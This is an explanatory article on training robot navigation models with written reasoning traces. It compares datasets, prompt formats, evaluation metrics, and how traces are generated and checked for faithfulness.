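# Chain-of-thought supervision for robot navigation: producing step-by-step reasoning traces and testing whether they make robots safer

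## Navigation models that give a written reason for each movement

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics concerned with how robots move through places where people walk, such as pavements, hospital corridors and shopping centres. A robot has to reach its destination while keeping clear of people, staying off flower beds and waiting at red lights. Since about 2023, several research groups have built navigation systems on top of language models, and some of these systems write a short text for each movement. The text describes the scene, lists the social rules that apply, sets out the consequences of different movements, and ends with a single choice such as "Go Straight" or "Stay Still". Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought (CoT).

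Developers hope that training robots on written reasons for each movement will help them choose better movements and let people see why the robots chose them. A system can achieve one of these goals without the other.

### From camera image to movement

A navigation policy is the trained model that turns what the robot observes into its next action. It works in a loop: the camera delivers an image, the policy picks an action, the motors carry it out, and the next image shows the result. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, a system from Alibaba's mapping division that steers a four-legged robot, treat the policy as a function of three inputs. In simplified notation:

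$$(a_1, \dots, a_5) = \pi_\theta(\text{images},\ \text{positions},\ \text{goal})$$

The images are the recent camera views, the positions are where the robot took them, the goal is a point on the ground plane, and $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the next five movements. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers in the network that training adjusts.

Most of that training is imitation. An expert, either a person or planning software with a map, takes the robot along a good route. Developers record what the robot saw and what the expert did (the expert action) at each step, and training then adjusts $\theta$ until the policy gives the expert action a high probability. Because experts make few mistakes, their recordings contain little about how to recover from one. Guo and colleagues therefore added artificial examples in which the robot starts beside the route, facing 45 to 90 degrees away from it, and is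 shown the way back to a point five metres further on.

Developers use language models for navigation because classical planners represent only geometry. These planners work on grids of free and occupied space, which leave most of the social meaning of a scene unmodelled, as Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*. They treat two people in conversation as two obstacles with a gap between them. A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, has already learned from internet data what a conversation or a pedestrian signal looks like. To turn a VLM into a policy, developers fine-tune it, continuing its training on robot data until it produces actions as well as words. The action may be a phrase from a fixed list (a discrete action) or a code for a number. In the robot-arm models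 that Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) built on in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, each dimension of the arm's movement has 256 possible values, each with its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.

A VLM of this kind generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a trace written before the action could influence that action. Generating tokens one at a time also makes the model slow. Cai and colleagues put the delay of a VLM at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, while a robot moving among people commonly needs new control commands ten times a second or more. In the design they describe, a fast conventional controller steers the robot and reuses the latest VLM output until a new one arrives.

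### One example from input to output

For SocialNav, Guo and colleagues prompted a 72-billion-parameter teacher VLM to write 825,000 traces for training a much smaller policy. All the training examples have the same layout. The trained model produced the trace below in that layout, at a street corner that was not in its training data, and the wording is condensed here.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
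| Images in | Camera views from four earlier moments and from the present one |
| Past positions in | Four earlier points in a nearly straight line behind the robot, the first at (0.12, −4.12), and now (0, 0); the first number runs to the right, the second forward |
| Goal in | (22.66, 47.71) |
| Allowed actions | Seven: Go Straight, Stay Still, and moves backward, to either side, or diagonally forward to either side |
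| Reasoning trace out | The robot has been moving steadily forward. Its goal is ahead and to the right, but a road lies that way. Straight ahead is a marked crossing with a green pedestrian signal. Safety ranks above social rules, and social rules above progress. Right or forward-right would lead into traffic, standing still would waste the green light, and left leads away from the goal. Going forward begins a legal crossing. |
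| Discrete action out | Go Straight |

The goal is about 25 degrees to the right, so a policy based only on distance would have moved the robot into the road. The text gives a sensible reason for not doing so. It also discusses "Turn Around" as an option, although that is not in the list of allowed actions. This is a small sign that fluent text can fail to match the robot's real options.

A separate network, which Guo and colleagues call the action expert, computes the robot's path from the VLM's internal features, so the written "Go Straight" does not itself move the robot's legs. Their equation for those features includes the images, the positions and the goal, but not the written trace. The text and the path may well agree because both depend on the same VLM, but that agreement would not show that the text produced the path.

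### What the text is for

A trace can serve as a training signal. Learning to write it changes the model's weights, and the model may then act better even if it writes no trace while driving. A trace can also serve as a working step that the robot's next action depends on, or as an explanation for the people who supervise the robot. *MUSON* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 10,110 images from streets, malls and similar places, has separate fields for two of these purposes. Each sample has a "Reasoning" entry, which leads up to the action, and after the action an "Explanation", a first-person justification meant for users.

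An invented case shows that reasoning traces can serve one purpose and fail at others. A hospital robot reaches an open door just as a porter walks out. It writes, "A person is coming through the door and has right of way, so I wait," and stops. A second robot, trained on the same runs without any text, brushes past people in doorways, so the traces evidently helped somewhat in training. Then an engineer intercepts the first robot's text before it has chosen its action and substitutes "The corridor is clear." The robot still stops, because it stops at every open door, with or without a porter. The traces were therefore useful as a training signal, but the robot did not rely on them to choose its action. As an explanation they were worse than nothing, because the ward supervisor who reads the log will believe that the robot watches for people when it actually reacts to doors.

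The hospital robot's reasoning trace lacks both causal dependence and faithfulness. Causal dependence means that changing the trace while holding everything else fixed changes the action. Faithfulness means that the trace states the considerations that actually produced the action.

*LightNav-0* (Light Origins Team, 2026) replaces sentences with two tokens, one marking a spot on the image where the robot can go and the other marking the goal. The model uses both tokens to compute its path. An engineer can plot the points on the image and check them, but they don't include a reason for the movement.

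Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, found that direct fine-tuning brought the models' descriptions, predictions and reasoning much closer to the reference texts, but the share of correct actions rose only a little. Their text scores measure similarity of meaning and are lenient, so two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right" can still be scored as very similar.

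In a more direct comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same small VLM on either actions alone or the full five-part samples. On MUSON, the traces raised the share of correct actions from 55.0 to 69.0 per cent. On SNEI, an older dataset that Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social-LLaVA*, the traces lowered that share from 62.4 to 57.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to SNEI texts whose reasoning and actions do not match. The model trained on full samples also writes its reasoning before its answer at test time, so the 14-point gain on MUSON could come from what it learned in training, from having the written reasoning available when it answers, or from both.

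### What counts as safe

Avoiding collisions is the obvious part. Keeping a distance from people is a stricter demand, and Cai and colleagues write it as a constraint on every planned path:

$$d(x_k, \hat{h}^i_k) \ge d_{\min}$$

At each future moment $k$, the robot's position $x_k$ must be at least $d_{\min}$ from $\hat{h}^i_k$, the predicted position of person $i$. The constraint therefore protects people only as well as the system predicts where they will walk.

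Safe behaviour here also includes staying on permitted ground. The annotators for SocialNav marked pavements, pedestrian streets, marked crossings, plazas and outdoor steps as permitted, and ruled out vehicle lanes, bicycle lanes, ornamental lawns, flower beds and water. Robots must also obey signals and right of way. Distance measures can't test this, because a robot that crosses an empty road on red breaks the rule without touching anyone. In principle, written reasoning could help most with these rules, since people already state them in words.

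### How tests score a robot

Success rate (SR) is the share of runs that reach the goal under the benchmark's own rules. On the indoor benchmarks that Lin, Nie and colleagues (2024) used for *NavCoT*, a run succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of the target. Guo and colleagues require the same distance and fewer than three collisions, so a run with two collisions can still succeed. Because SR measures arrival, a rise in it is weak evidence of safety.

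Success weighted by path length (SPL) also takes account of detours. In its usual form,

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ the length of the route the robot took. A successful run of 25 metres where 20 would have done scores 0.8. More is not always better: when Guo and colleagues added a training stage that rewarded keeping well inside the permitted areas, SR went up from 84.4 to 86.1 per cent and SPL fell from 79.4 to 77.4, because walkways are often longer than short cuts.

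The other distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test scores single predictions against recorded data. In MUSON, which is open-loop, the model sees one image, with no goal and no past positions, and picks one of six actions. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested chose the experts' action in 77.7 per cent of 2,022 test images. Human evaluators who looked at each image judged that the chosen action would have caused a collision in 6.1 per cent of cases, so most of the "wrong" answers looked harmless. But the evaluators saw only a single frame, and no robot carried out the actions.

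In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the robot, so each movement affects what it sees next. Guo and colleagues built nine simulated scenes, including parks, streets and a campus, each with 20 pairs of start and goal points. The simulated pedestrians follow their own routes and do not make way for the robot. A slightly wrong turn gives the policy a view that may not have been in its training data. Its next choice may then be worse, and the errors add up. Open-loop tests do not measure this effect, so a good open-loop score is weak evidence of how well a robot will drive.

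### Where the method came from

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022 and originated outside robotics. Researchers found that a large language model solves multi-step problems more reliably when the worked examples in its prompt include the intermediate steps, not just the answers.

*NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) applied written reasoning to navigation without training any models. GPT-4 received no images of the simulated building, so other models turned 24 views around the robot into captions and lists of nearby objects. GPT-4 took these with the instruction and a summary of earlier steps, wrote out its reasoning, and then named the next place to go. It could split an instruction into sub-goals and revise a plan that had gone wrong, but it did clearly worse than models trained for the task. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the information lost in turning pictures into captions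 and history into summaries.

NavCoT fine-tunes a language model to reason before each movement. At each step the model names the landmark it expects next, picks the option that matches, and acts on it. If the instruction is to walk to the mirror and on through the open door, and the agent is already at the mirror, the model should write "open door", select the view that shows one, and go there. Lin and colleagues derived the training texts from the expert's actions. They labelled the option the expert took as the match, and chose as the expected landmark whichever one in the instruction best fitted the expert's next view. The written reasoning therefore always agrees with the action, but it may not reflect what the expert was thinking. NavCoT beat a GPT-4 navigator by about 7 per cent in relative terms according to the abstract, but by about 7 points according to the introduction, which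 is a larger claim.

Zawalski and colleagues took the next step with robot arms. They trained a model to write a plan, the current sub-task, the direction of movement and the image positions of the gripper and nearby objects before each action. It succeeded on unfamiliar tasks 28 percentage points more often than the same kind of model without the text, and people could correct the arm by editing what the model had written. But the model had to generate 350 tokens per step instead of 7. These results are for manipulation, where a delay before acting rarely puts a passer-by at risk.

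In 2025, Payandeh and colleagues introduced SNEI, a dataset for robots that move among people. Human annotators wrote the descriptions, predictions and reasons for about 2,000 encounters between a robot and pedestrians. Later users of the dataset report much smaller numbers, with Liu and colleagues citing 810 conversations and Xiao and Yamasaki citing 325 images. Fifteen judges preferred the answers of the model trained on SNEI to those of GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, they rated only text, and in the demonstration on a real robot, a hard-coded rule converted the model's text into "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right".

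SocialNav and MUSON came out later the same year. Since then, datasets have grown, while models have begun to write less text per decision. In *VLingNav*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled 2.9 million navigation samples with reasoning annotations and trained their model to write only when a situation calls for it. The Light Origins Team cut the text to two tokens. They cited an earlier navigation study, *Aux-Think*, for the finding that text helps most as a training signal, since writing a long rationale at every step takes time and can make control worse.

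## Choosing what the reasoning must cover and which actions are allowed

Developers have to set the format of reasoning traces before producing them in bulk. The format specifies what the writer sees, what the trace must discuss, and which actions it may end in. It also limits which mistakes anyone can find afterwards. For example, if the format doesn't require a prediction of where people will walk, leaving one out doesn't count as a mistake.

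### The prompt behind SocialNav's traces

Guo and colleagues published the full prompt they gave their teacher model. In it, they assign the model the role of "Thinking Module" in a robot dog's navigation system and require a chain of thought for every movement, explaining why the final decision is the best available. The model must first review all the input (the robot's own state, the goal and the surroundings), then write out its reasoning and evaluate every plausible alternative, and finally select exactly one action from a list of seven.

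The input coordinates have no units, times or speeds, so the model can only roughly estimate the robot's speed from the spacing of the points. People and vehicles have no coordinates and appear only in the images. The input also omits the expert action, so the teacher has to choose an action itself.

The output is a single block of text with two segments, "CoT" for the reasoning and "Decision" for the action, and no headings or remarks around them. A short program can extract the decision and compare it with the seven permitted names, but it can do little with the reasoning because the prompt does not divide that segment into parts.

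The prompt also contains no rules about crossings, right of way or personal space, and it does not rank safety above speed, even though Guo and colleagues describe the reasoning as a comparison of actions under social and geometric constraints. The trained model still ranked its rules in the street-corner trace, which Guo and colleagues call a learned hierarchy. The ranking most likely came from the teacher model's tendencies, which the smaller model picked up from the traces. A teacher with different tendencies could have put progress above courtesy without violating the specification. For MUSON, by contrast, Liu and colleagues wrote physical feasibility, social compliance and "safety first" into their models' instructions.

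### Auditing the crossing example

A little arithmetic is enough to test the street-corner trace against its own input. The goal is at (22.66, 47.713), so

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{22.66^2 + 47.713^2} \approx 52.8, \qquad \text{angle} = \arctan\frac{22.66}{47.713} \approx 25.4^\circ$$

If the units are metres, the goal is about 53 metres away. The table below gives the progress towards the goal for each metre the robot moves, using 45 degrees for the diagonal moves because the prompt does not define them.

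| Action | Degrees off the goal | Progress per metre | Treatment in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go Straight | 25 | 0.90 m | Chosen, under the name "Move Forward" |
| Move Forward-Right | 20 | 0.94 m | Rejected: leads into the road |
| Move Right | 65 | 0.43 m | Rejected: leads into the road |
| Move Forward-Left | 70 | 0.34 m | Missing |
| Move Left | 115 | −0.43 m | Rejected: wrong direction |
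| Move Backward | 155 | −0.90 m | Missing |
| Stay Still | – | 0 m | Rejected: wastes the green light |
| Turn Around (not on the list) | – | – | Rejected: wrong direction |

Forward-Right is the closest match to the goal's direction, but the robot makes only four centimetres less progress per metre by going straight and using the crossing. If Forward-Right meant a turn of more than about 51 degrees, Go Straight would be the closest match. The goal and the rules therefore conflict only mildly, and the example is poor evidence of what the model would do if the legal route led away from the goal.

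The trace covers five of the seven permitted actions. Omitting Move Backward is harmless, since the prompt requires only plausible alternatives and the goal lies ahead. Omitting Move Forward-Left is a flaw, because that action would still bring the robot closer to the goal and the trace includes no reason against it. Like "Turn Around", the name "Move Forward" is not on the list, but it obviously means Go Straight, which Guo and colleagues give as the final decision.

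A program that compares names would catch all of these faults in any number of traces, but it would miss a more serious omission. The trace infers from the green signal that vehicles will give way, without reporting whether any are approaching or turning. The trace still fits the format because the prompt requires no separate entry for things that move.

### Formats with named parts

The SNEI and MUSON datasets both divide a trace into five named parts. Each part gives a checker something different to work with.

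| Part | Content | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Who and what is in view, and where | The image |
| Prediction | Where each person is likely to go next | Later frames of the same recording |
| Reasoning | What the robot should do, given the scene, the prediction and social norms | The two earlier parts, and the action that follows |
| Action | One movement: free text in SNEI, one of six phrases in MUSON | The annotators' choice |
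| Explanation | A first-person account of what the robot does and why | The reasoning and the action |

For SNEI, Payandeh and colleagues focused the perception part on people's clothing, position, distance and movement. This can leave out obstacles that explain the robot's action. In one of their own examples, someone walks towards a robot in a narrow passage partly blocked by a pillar. Their model, Social-LLaVA, correctly decides to stop and let the person through, but its perception text describes only the corridor and the person. It omits the pillar, which is why the robot and the person can't easily pass each other. A reader would conclude that the robot stops for anyone who approaches in a corridor. MUSON requires the perception part to include fixed obstacles as well as people.

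In the same trace the person walks "from north to south", which nobody can check because a camera image doesn't show compass directions. Liu and colleagues allow only directions relative to the camera, such as "front-left", which a reader can compare with the image.

SNEI's one advantage is that, besides the free text, its annotators chose labels from fixed options. These labels include the type and distance of people and obstacles, and which way people face. A program could compare the labels with the text and flag any nearby person the perception part leaves out.

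Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, set stricter rules for what each stage of the reasoning may contain. Their models answer multiple-choice questions about social scenes rather than navigate. A question might ask, for example, what a speaker in a picture means by an ambiguous remark. In the first of CoCoT's three stages, perception, the model may describe only what is visible. In the situation stage it works out what is going on between the people, and in the norm stage it judges which answer best fits social conventions.

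When Park and colleagues produced traces for training, they rejected any that used words for mental states in the perception stage, put the stages in the wrong order, or had a situation stage that did not refer back to anything in the perception stage. Under these rules, a pavement robot's trace could say "a man stands at the kerb, facing the road" in the perception stage, but "a man wants to cross" would belong in the situation stage. If the trace is wrong about the man, an engineer can then see whether the error is in the description or the interpretation.

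A perception stage like this can also be checked automatically. Park and colleagues took the concrete noun phrases from GPT-4o's perception texts and ran an object detector on the images to look for them. It found matches for 81.2 per cent of the phrases on a benchmark of ambiguous remarks and 72.5 per cent on one of video clips. An object detector can't test whether two people are facing each other, so they also had another VLM judge each visual claim, which confirmed about nine in ten of the claims on which it gave a definite verdict. Both checks cover only what the text mentions, so a perception stage that leaves out a cyclist can still get a perfect score. For a robot, such an omission is more dangerous than a false claim. CoCoT also has no stage for predicting movement, so MUSON's five parts are a better starting point for navigation.

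Even a trace that passes every check may be unfaithful, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because the checks compare its text only with the image and with itself.

Adding more parts to the reasoning does not reliably improve answers. With GPT-4o, accuracy on the ambiguous remarks rose with each stage that Park and colleagues added, from 61.6 per cent with none to 67.4 with all three. But on the video clips, which test understanding of what people think and want, the first two stages lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 66.4 per cent, and only the complete format raised it, to 72.3. An earlier method, which lists the objects in the picture and their relations before any reasoning, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ambiguous remarks by 11.5 points. This suggests that a detailed description of a scene helps little unless something connects it to the decision.

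The one comparison from navigation is small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAction-SocialNav*, trained a two-billion-parameter VLM to describe a scene, predict movements and then list suitable actions in order of preference. The model's first choice was acceptable in 58 of 79 test images without written reasoning and in 59 with it. Adding the reasoning raised the average share of unacceptable actions in its lists from 30.6 to 32.5 per cent. The best version had no written reasoning, only an instruction to score and revise the answer silently and to compete with other AI models. Its first choice was acceptable in 60 images, and the average share of unacceptable actions was 26.4 per cent. With so few images, the first-choice results are too close to show which of the three formats is best.

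### What a short list of actions leaves out

Liu and colleagues favour a fixed list because choosing among a few phrases is easier for a model than predicting exact distances, and because a phrase fits naturally at the end of a chain of written reasoning. But a fixed list is less precise. With directions 45 degrees apart, a path that bends 20 degrees to the right still counts as straight ahead, and a robot that walked three metres straight ahead would end up about a metre from the middle of the path.

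SocialNav avoids this problem because its action expert computes the exact path separately. Wang and colleagues want a conventional planner to do the same job for their model. They accept that six actions may be too few where a robot needs precise control of its speed or path.

Neither SocialNav's action list nor MUSON's includes slowing down, although people often give way by slowing down. The two lists also suit different bodies. SocialNav's robot dog can step sideways or backward but has no action for turning on the spot. MUSON, which draws on recordings from a person's point of view, has Turn Left and Turn Right but no action for moving backward.

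SNEI's free text is more flexible because an annotator can combine an action with a condition for ending it, such as stopping and waiting for a clear path. But somebody then has to turn that sentence into motion. The three commands in Payandeh and colleagues' robot demonstration did not include a stop, so none of them would have matched Social-LLaVA's sensible decision in the narrow passage.

### When most examples go forward

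In most recorded navigation, the robot or person moves ahead. Liu and colleagues report that "move forward" and "stop" together make up about 78 per cent of the actions in SNEI. A model can score well on data like these without using the image.

Suppose a test has 100 images. The annotators chose Move Forward in 80 of them, a diagonal in 12 (six to each side), Stop in four and a turn in four (two to each side). Policy A always moves forward. Policy B gets all 20 of the less common cases right but stops needlessly in 25 of the 80 Move Forward images.

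| Measure | Policy A (always forward) | Policy B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct actions | 80% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Goes ahead where it should stop or turn | 8 images | 0 images |

Policy A has the higher share of correct actions, although it would walk on in every scene that called for a stop. Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each action separately and then averaging the scores:

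$$\text{Macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c=1}^{6}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Here $P_c$ is the share of the policy's choices of action $c$ that are correct, and $R_c$ is the share of the images calling for action $c$ in which the policy chose it. The average weights each action equally, so Stop counts as much as Move Forward, however rare Stop is. Policy A scores 0.89 on Move Forward and zero on the other five actions, so its average is 0.15.

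The last row of the table shows how Liu and colleagues counted collisions in the first version of MUSON, before they switched to human judges. They counted a collision whenever the model moved forward or diagonally where the annotators had chosen to stop or turn. This rule misses a diagonal step to the wrong side. If the annotators chose forward-right to avoid a child on the left, a model that went forward-left towards the child would still count as safe.

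Liu and colleagues selected the 800 images in that first version to make the mix of actions more even. They kept 453 examples of Move Forward, or 56.6 per cent, because a model trained on fewer might become too cautious. They included equal numbers of left and right examples, with 118 for each diagonal and 32 for each turn, so that a model could not gain by favouring one side. The other 47 images were examples of stopping.

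The later version, with 10,110 images, is less evenly split among the actions. The scores that Liu and colleagues published for each action imply that its 2,022 test images include 1,112 for Move Forward, 484 for forward-right, 322 for forward-left and 80 for Stop. Only 16 are right turns and 8 are left turns, so one more correct answer raises the left-turn score by 12.5 points.

A policy that always moved forward would be correct on 55.0 per cent of the images in this test set. The small VLM that Liu and colleagues trained on actions alone also scored 55.0 per cent. It may not have moved forward every time, but its score is no evidence that it had learned anything beyond the most common action. The 14-point gain from adding traces may therefore mean that they helped a model that had failed to learn the task, which is a weaker result than improving one that already worked.

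### Scenes with more than one acceptable action

These scores are also based on the assumption that every image has one right answer. Payandeh and colleagues warn that a scene may allow several polite responses, or none that people agree on, and they leave open how annotation and training should handle this.

Wang and colleagues addressed the first case by having annotators go through 789 images again and give each a ranked list drawn from the same six actions as MUSON's. The annotators first removed actions that would cause a collision or take the robot off permitted ground. They ranked the rest by how comfortable a distance each would keep from people, then by how much forward progress it would make. They listed stop only where it was necessary or as a fallback. Unlike the rules behind the ranking in SocialNav's trace, these are written down, so a second annotator can apply them and compare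 results.

In one scene, the annotators' list of acceptable actions is "Stop", then "Move forward". If a dataset recorded only "Stop", a model that moved forward would count as wrong, but under the new scoring its first choice is acceptable. If its full answer were "Move forward, Turn left", it would get full marks for the first choice and an error rate of 0.5, because one of its two actions, "Turn left", is not on the list.

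However, the scoring does not use the annotators' ranking. All five of the measures Wang and colleagues define test only whether an action is on the list. One gives more weight to the actions a model names first, but it treats every acceptable action as equally good. A model that answers "Move forward, Stop" therefore gets the same score as one that answers "Stop, Move forward", even if the annotators put Stop first because it leaves a pedestrian more room.

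Ambiguous scenes also cause problems for the written reasoning. SocialNav's prompt asks for one action and an explanation of why it is the best, and the crossing trace describes the chosen action as "uniquely optimal". That description is reasonable when the alternative is walking into traffic. But when waiting and walking on are both acceptable, the prompt can lead the writer to invent an objection to one of them, and a model trained on the result may learn that objection as if it were a social rule.

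## Producing the reasoning traces and checking them

A large dataset needs hundreds of thousands of reasoning traces. Some developers have people write them, while others use a teacher model. Those who use a teacher model either have it choose the action based on the scene, or put the correct action in the prompt and ask for an explanation. Each method produces a different kind of error, and the usual checks catch some of these errors far better than others.

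### Traces written by people

SNEI's annotators wrote over 40,000 question-answer pairs about 2,000 scenes, choosing the robot's action and giving the reasons for it. People recognise a queue or a family saying goodbye without prompting, but they write traces slowly. If a careful trace takes five minutes, 2,000 traces take about 170 hours. The 825,000 traces behind SocialNav would take almost 69,000 hours, or about 38 years of full-time work. People are also not always consistent, and Liu and colleagues reported mismatches in SNEI that show this.

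*AutoSpatial* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines a small amount of manual annotation with a large set of automatically labelled question-answer pairs that teach a VLM about spatial relations. This division of work is sensible because software can often establish that a pedestrian is to the front-left, but a person still has to judge whether the robot should let her pass.

### A teacher that picks the action

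For SocialNav, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B first-person images and the prompt described earlier, and the model returned the reasoning and the decision. The method is inexpensive and works on any footage from which developers can reconstruct a path.

The teacher may pick a bad action and write a convincing argument for it. Guo and colleagues report no comparison between the teacher's decisions and the expert's path, no filter on the traces and no human review of them, so nobody outside the project can tell how often the teacher chose badly. They took much more care with another part of the same dataset, the images that mark where a robot may walk. A VLM screened out unsuitable frames, and human annotators outlined the permitted ground by hand to produce 1.2 million samples.

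Some errors are likely, because large models still have trouble working out exact 3D positions from images. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) cite this weakness in *More Than Meets the Eye?* as their reason for giving a teacher more than images. The stray "Turn Around" in SocialNav's street-corner trace may come from unfiltered teacher traces, although the small model could have produced it on its own.

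A bad decision in a trace does less damage in SocialNav than in a model whose text selects the movement, because the action expert learns from expert paths. But the traces still help train the VLM whose features the action expert uses.

### A teacher that starts from the answer

Putting the expert's action in the teacher model's prompt removes most wrong decisions, at least where the expert was right, but the model then has to generate a justification for an action it did not choose.

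Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aux-Think*, used the same teacher model as SocialNav in this way to build R2R-CoT-320k, a dataset for robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. At every step the teacher got the instruction, the earlier views, the current view and the next action, which the prompt presented as the final answer. The prompt asked the teacher to write like a person thinking deeply, with expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm", and encouraged it to verify its own reasoning. Each resulting text explains a single movement, such as a 15-degree turn. Most have 200 to 300 words, and some have more than 450.

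The hesitation in these traces is artificial, because the answer was already fixed when the teacher wrote "wait". A model trained on them learns to imitate the wording of a check and may not learn to check anything. The teacher's reasons for each action are also guesses. The recorded runs follow optimal routes, so the geometry of the route usually determines whether a turn is 15 degrees or 30. The teacher has only the instruction and the images, so it has to explain the turn by the doorways and hallways in view.

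Wang and colleagues describe their traces as leading faithfully to the correct next action. This is a weaker property than faithfulness in the sense used here, because it requires only that the reasoning end in the correct action. The traces also follow optimal routes, so they contain no examples of how to reason after a wrong turn. Wang and colleagues say this is why models that reasoned during a run performed poorly.

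In driving, Song and colleagues gave their teacher model much more information. Their dataset, DriveMind, draws on nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs with detailed annotations. A program extracts the lanes, traffic light states, and every annotated vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other obstacle within 20 metres. GPT-4.1 adds a description of each object's appearance, such as "a white SUV". The model then receives the camera images, these facts and the path the human driver then took, and explains the driver's decision. Finally, the pipeline adds a sentence that presents the plan as a consequence of the reasoning.

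The prompt also tells GPT-4.1 to write as if it were extrapolating from the present and not to mention the known future path. The text therefore reads like a forecast even though the prompt contained the outcome.

The 20-metre limit could also lead the explanation to name the wrong cause. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so a driver who brakes early is often reacting to something further away. The images may show the real cause, but a pedestrian on the list of nearby objects is easier to cite.

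*PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added traces to DROID, an existing collection of robot-arm manipulation recordings. In its pipeline, ARC-Trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro processes the whole video of an episode, writes an account of it and selects the important frames. For each of these frames, GPT-5.5 writes state checks, such as whether the gripper is open or the target is visible. It then writes the trace from the checks, the frame, the task and the account of the episode. The pipeline labelled about 74,740 of 95,658 episodes, with about 16 traces each. Most of the others had no usable task instruction.

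The state checks make the final step easier, but they are also a model's output. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say that these are descriptions of visual evidence, not measurements. In their published example, a robot has to put a marker pen in a pot. The pen is described as upright in two early traces, as "still lying on the tabletop" in a later one, and as upright or nearly upright again in the next, although the robot has only just touched it. "Lying" may be loose wording, but the difference matters because a robot needs a different grasp for a pen that has fallen over.

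Another trace in the same example handles missing information well. The robot is holding the pen, and the trace states that the pot is not visible in this frame before recommending a move towards it, so a reader can tell that the pot's location came from somewhere other than the picture.

The four machine-written datasets differ most in how much the teacher had to go on that the robot will lack.

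| Dataset | Traces | Information the robot lacks when it runs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNav | 825,000 | None | Wrong decision with good arguments |
| R2R-CoT-320k | Over 320,000 | The next action | Invented reason, staged doubt |
| DriveMind (driving) | About 50,000 | Annotated positions of objects and the driver's future path | Hindsight in the form of a forecast |
| ARC-Trace (manipulation) | About 1.2 million | An account of the whole episode | Hindsight, and errors carried over from earlier steps |

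Traces with invented reasons can still be useful as a training signal, as they were in *Aux-Think*. They do more harm when someone reads them as explanations or when the policy has to act on them.

### One scene written both ways

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a pavement while its operator walks a few steps behind with a remote control. A parked van is just ahead, and a woman stands in a shop doorway looking at her phone. The operator hears a scooter behind the van and stops the robot, so the expert action is Stay Still. Two seconds later a child rides out. When the operator stopped the robot, its camera showed the van and the woman but not the child, and the robot has no microphone.

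| What the teacher gets | Reasoning | Decision | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image and the goal | The pavement is clear and the woman is standing still, so the robot can continue. | Go Straight | Wrong decision |
| The image and the expert action | The woman in the doorway may step out, so the robot waits. | Stay Still | Wrong cause |
| The image, the expert action and the later frames | A child is coming out from behind the van, so the robot waits. | Stay Still | A cause the robot cannot see |

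A policy trained on traces like the one in the top row will drive past parked vans without pausing. A policy trained on the doorway explanation would stop for anyone standing at a shop, so it would hardly move on a busy street. The trace about the child is the closest to the truth, but the image the policy gets has no child in it, so at best the policy learns to write about children it can't see.

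A prompt like the one Song and colleagues used would change the last trace to "A child could come out from behind the van," but that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 100 similar scenes, with a child behind the van in five of them. The operator stops in those five, where the traces include a warning about a child, and drives on in the other 95, where the reason given is that the way is clear. The images give no way to tell the two groups apart, so the policy learns to assign stopping a probability of about 5 per cent. A person would conclude that the robot should slow down beside every parked van, but none of the 100 traces contains that advice.

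A teacher model that chooses the action itself can choose wrongly and pass the mistake on to the robot. If the teacher is instead given the correct action and asked to explain it, its explanation can be false or rely on information the robot can't observe. Adding information to the teacher's prompt makes the true cause of the action easier to find, but also makes it more likely that the robot can't observe that cause.

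### Comparing the decision with the expert's

The most direct check compares the teacher's action with the expert's. This is uninformative if the teacher's prompt included the expert's action, but it would suit SocialNav, and it requires little more than the next point on the recorded path. That point's coordinates give the direction of movement, just as the goal's coordinates gave the goal's direction in the crossing example. With diagonal moves at 45 degrees, anything within 22.5 degrees of straight ahead counts as Go Straight. A next point of (0.2, 0.9) gives about 13 degrees and means Go Straight, while (0.6, 0.8) gives about 37 degrees and means Move Forward-Right. If the robot hardly moved, the expert action is Stay Still.

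The raw share of matches can mislead, because most examples go forward. Here is an invented comparison for 100 scenes, with all the other actions treated as one:

| | Expert goes straight | Expert does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher goes straight | 74 | 16 |
| Teacher does something else | 6 | 4 |

The teacher matches the expert in 78 scenes, which sounds good. But it goes straight in 90 scenes and the expert in 80, so they would match in 74 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached:

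$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.15$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This teacher identified only 4 of the 20 moments when the expert stopped or turned.

Deleting the 22 mismatches and training on the other 78 scenes would make the dataset worse in one important respect. Stops and turns would fall from 20 per cent of the scenes to about 5 per cent, and these are the situations in which the teacher was weak and the robot most needs examples.

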